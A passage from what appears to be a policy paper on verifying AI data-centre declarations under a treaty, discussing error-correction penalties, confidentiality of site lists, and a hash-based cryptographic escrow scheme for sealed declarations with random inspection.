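Heavy penalties may make honest operators afraid to report their own mistakes. The remedy is to let operators correct errors without penalty, which also leaves inspectors with fewer honest mistakes to investigate. Suppose that 23 of 100 declarations contain honest errors, in line with the first European data-centre returns, and 5 are deliberately false. If inspectors identify all 28, only 18 per cent of their cases will involve deception. If operators correct 20 of the honest errors first, the share rises to 63 per cent.

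Syria's amendments show how a state can abuse this offer. It could wait for inspectors to find a discrepancy, then amend its declaration just enough to explain it. The offer should therefore end when the authority asks about an entry or selects the site for inspection. An operator that corrects a large error after buying a chip-testing firm or merging with a competitor is more believable than one that corrects the same entry three times. The authority should keep every earlier version of a declaration to tell these cases apart.

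The penalty for not declaring a site also has to be close to the penalty for declaring it falsely. A much heavier penalty for lying will lead violators to stay off the register, which at least leaves their sites on the search list, while a much heavier penalty for not declaring will lead them to register and lie.

### Keeping declarations secret

Operators and governments have good reason to object to declarations, because a list of every large cluster, its chips and its users would help competitors, hackers and enemy planners. A government may refuse to declare a site for this reason alone, and its refusal would look the same as one meant to hide illicit computing.

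Some rivals already share such lists. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, India and Pakistan tell each other the facilities' locations every January, and they have done so through several crises. This shows that a state can disclose sensitive locations to an enemy, though the other side probably already knew most of them.

Confidential reporting to a small inspectorate that publishes only totals partly answers the objection. The most sensitive documents could stay on site, where inspectors would read them without taking copies. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips that report their own location might reveal only the general area. They also warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so a stolen key could be used to make repeated false declarations that looked genuine.

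An inspectorate can leak or suffer a break-in, however, and a state may not trust it at all. Cryptographic escrow avoids handing over the contents. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed it for nuclear declarations, with North Korea as an obvious application. A simple version for AI sites would work like this:

1. The state writes one entry for each site, giving its location, chips and use, and adds a long random number to each.
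2. It computes a hash of every entry and gives the inspectorate only the hashes.
3. Later, the inspectorate selects some of the hashes at random, and the state reveals those entries and their random numbers.
4. The inspectorate recomputes the hashes. If they match, the state hasn't changed the entries since step 2, and inspectors can visit the sites to check them.

Without the random number, an outsider could hash every plausible address and chip count until one matched a sealed entry. If 5 of 100 sealed entries are false, opening 20 at random and inspecting those sites gives the same 68 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, while the other 80 sites stay secret. If inspectors find a suspicious building by other means, they can ask the state to open the entry for it, and a state that has no such entry can't add one later.

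A state could seal a false entry, leave sites out of its declaration, or refuse to open an entry when asked. The treaty would have to count a refusal as a violation.

Escrow also makes the search harder, because an analyst can't rule out a site while its entry is sealed. She would have to ask the state about every building that set off an alarm. The state would learn from each question what she had found, and each answer would reveal a site. Asking about 65 false alarms, as in the earlier example without a register, would soon remove most of the secrecy.

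A reasonable compromise is to split the declaration. The state would give the inspectorate, in confidence, the same basic facts that non-AI sites would declare, such as location and maximum power, which it needs for its search. The state would seal the chip counts, users and planned training runs, and open them only for the sites that inspectors select.
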